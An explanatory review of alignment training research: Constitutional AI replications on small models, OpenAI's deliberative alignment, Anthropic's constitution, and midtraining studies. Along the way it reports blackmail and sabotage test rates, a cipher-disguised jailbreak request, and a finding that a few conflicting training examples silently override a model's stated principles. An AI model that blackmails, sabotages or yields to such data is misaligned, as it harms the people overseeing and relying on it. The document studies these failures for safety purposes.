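*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B. In the first stage, the model answered Anthropic's provocative prompts, then criticised and revised its answers using Anthropic's critique and revision requests. Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the revisions. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

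Zhang does not mention exemplars, and the sample conversation in the paper has none. A dataset from Zhang's follow-up project has a name similar to that of Hugging Face's dataset, so the data may have come from a recipe that used exemplars.

The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the score for the second turn of each conversation dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. The final model sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly inviting more questions and wishing the user a great day with a smiley face. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis.

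Training can make such a habit stronger than it was in the data. Suppose 60% of revisions in some context continue with an emoji. A model that always chooses the most likely next token will add one every time, and will add another if an emoji is still the most likely next token.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability, one that appears only in larger models. But the study tested only one size of model, and Hugging Face's slightly smaller model lost no helpfulness. Hugging Face also mixed in ordinary conversations, which Zhang doesn't report doing, and used a stronger model to write the revisions. Either difference, or the exemplars, could explain Hugging Face's better result. A few clean examples might have discouraged the emojis, but a short program could also have deleted them.

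In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a Stanford student project, Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to clean the training data. The model removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings, with strict instructions not to make any answer more or less willing to help. It cleaned the revisions before the first stage of training and the pairs of answers before the second, about 22,000 responses in all. Zhang doesn't mention exemplars either.

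The project reports that training was "collapse-free", but the evidence is weak because it comes from training curves. For example, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the right answer rose from 31.6% to 67.6%. This suggests the model was learning the preferences, but a model can learn them and still repeat itself when it writes. Zhang notes that the curves match the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, which produced the repetitive model. Zhang had prepared tests of repetition, helpfulness and attack success but had not yet run them on the finished models.

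### Keeping the reasoning in the training data

Constitutional AI discards the critique before training, so the new model sees what a better answer looks like but not why it is better. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that keeps the reasons. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models. The steps are:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
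2. The model receives a safety-related prompt along with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification, a set of written policies. It reasons about the policies and writes an answer.
3. Another model, which can also see the policies, scores the results, and software discards the poor ones.
4. Software removes the specification from the prompt. The model trains on the user's prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
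5. In reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the policies.

After this training, the model can recall the policies without having them in its prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution cipher to disguise a request for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy against helping people break the law, identifies the cipher as a trick, and refuses.

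People wrote the policies, but they didn't write any of the reasoning or answers. OpenAI's announcement mentions no worked examples in the prompt, so the method seems to be zero-shot with a long and specific instruction. The three methods differ in what they keep for training:

| Method | In the prompt when the model writes the data | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, first stage | A principle, five exemplars, the question and the first answer | The question and the revision |
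| Deliberative alignment | Part of the safety specification and the question | The question, the reasoning about the policies and the answer |
| Anthropic's best transcripts in *Teaching Claude Why* | An instruction about values and the scenario | The scenario and an answer that explains its reasons |

According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, and it generalised well to safety scenarios unlike those in training. This is a weak test of the method because o1 differed from the other models in many ways. GPT-4o, for instance, didn't reason before answering, and reasoning could help a model recognise a harmful request written in cipher, whatever its safety training.

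Later researchers have used the method to pass safety reasoning from one model to another. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger reasoning model reads the policies and writes the reasoning and answers used to train a weaker model. Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts. The choice of teacher therefore also affects the data, separately from whether the prompt contains exemplars.

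### Anthropic's move from rules to reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic argues that a model that understands the reason for a rule should be able to apply it in situations nobody foresaw, whereas a model that is given only the rule may follow it too rigidly and produce bad results. Anthropic kept a few absolute rules for especially dangerous cases, such as help with a biological attack, because rules are more predictable and easier to test.

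Claude also uses the document to write training data: material that teaches later models what the constitution contains, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings resemble the AI labeller's verdicts in the original method. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors.

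### Do principles generalise better than demonstrations?

Choosing whether to train on principles or demonstrations is separate from choosing whether to put examples in a critique prompt. If a critic is given no examples, its revisions still serve as demonstrations when a model is trained on them. A critic given five examples can still write revisions that explain a principle at length. Evidence that explanations improve training is therefore not evidence that a critic works better without examples.

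In the blackmail experiments, one set of demonstration transcripts reduced misbehaviour to 15%, and another set that showed more of the reasoning reduced it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, but both sets were demonstrations. For someone writing exemplars, the most relevant lesson is to include good reasons in them.

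The researchers also tested a dataset much less like the blackmail scenarios, made up of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The advice data also produced the best overall score on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on scenarios close to the blackmail test had not reduced misbehaviour on such tests.

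One step in making this dataset closely resembles self-critique. After Claude wrote its advice, it reviewed the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in the prompt and rewrote its answer to fit that section better. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, so almost all the benefit depended on the rewrite. Anthropic mentions no examples in its description of the step.

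This is strong evidence that a revision step can make a lasting difference, though it isn't clear why. The prompt for the first answer already encouraged Claude to follow the constitution, so the rewrite did more than make up for a missing instruction. But the rewrite seems to have been the only step in which the model worked on the answer with the relevant section in its prompt. Including that section in the first prompt might have achieved much the same result.

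Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less encouraging result with a different set of documents. One version of a model similar to o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems making good choices, a second trained on the same number about bad choices, and a third trained on neither. All three then learned to reason about maths and code. The documents made the expected difference on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. On more realistic tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and on one test of concern for human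 well-being, the model trained on bad documents scored better.

These results suggest that what a model learns from stories about good behaviour, even stories that give the AI's reasons, may not carry over to a different kind of task. They don't directly contradict Anthropic's results, because the OpenAI documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a constitution, and the later training included no safety data.

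### Removing the examples from the training documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions and examples more directly. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading crews to voyages. A dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of rules about things like skill and whose turn it is. Because the world was fictional, the models could not have learned its rules elsewhere.

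In one experiment, versions of Gemma 3 12B first trained on documents about charter-following dispatchers. They then trained on assignments where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The test used cases where the two conflicted:

| Documents used in training | Chose the charter's crew (%) | Chose the cheapest crew (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated documents | 22 | 69 |
| Descriptions of the charter, without worked examples | 37 | 57 |
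| Descriptions and worked examples | 65 | 29 |

In this setting, at least, taking out the worked examples made the model much less likely to act on the principles. Documents with the examples raised charter-following by 43 points, while the same amount of text without them raised it by only 15. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

The researchers also checked whether models would follow rules they had read about but not practised. They trained models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the other two. Reading the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following those two rules from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two rules with descriptions. In a second setting, an invented programming language, models used the unpractised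 rules less often as they trained on examples of the others.

A few conflicting examples could also undo the effect of the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of test cases, but only 13% after the researchers replaced 164 of its 8,192 practice assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. These were only 2% of the examples, but no others showed price and charter in conflict, so they carried more information than their share suggests. If a critic makes the same mistake in a small number of revisions, and the rest of the data doesn't cover such cases, the mistake could have a similarly large effect.

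Both versions of that model could still recite the charter, and in conversation they were about equally likely to prefer following rules over making money, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

Explanations in a constitution can also change the reasons a model gives for its choices. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models trained to favour American products and certain cheeses. When asked about a choice, the model whose rules were presented as assigned by its constitution tended to cite the constitution. The model whose rules were justified by their benefits to America tended to cite jobs and industry. The model trained on bare rules mostly gave other reasons, such as how well a cheese melts. A model's explanation may therefore reflect the wording of its training more than the cause of its choice.

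Training that rewards good behaviour can generalise too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training scenarios, and the gains persisted when people or prompts pushed the models to misbehave. Varied training may partly explain this. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when they added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to its safety training, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.
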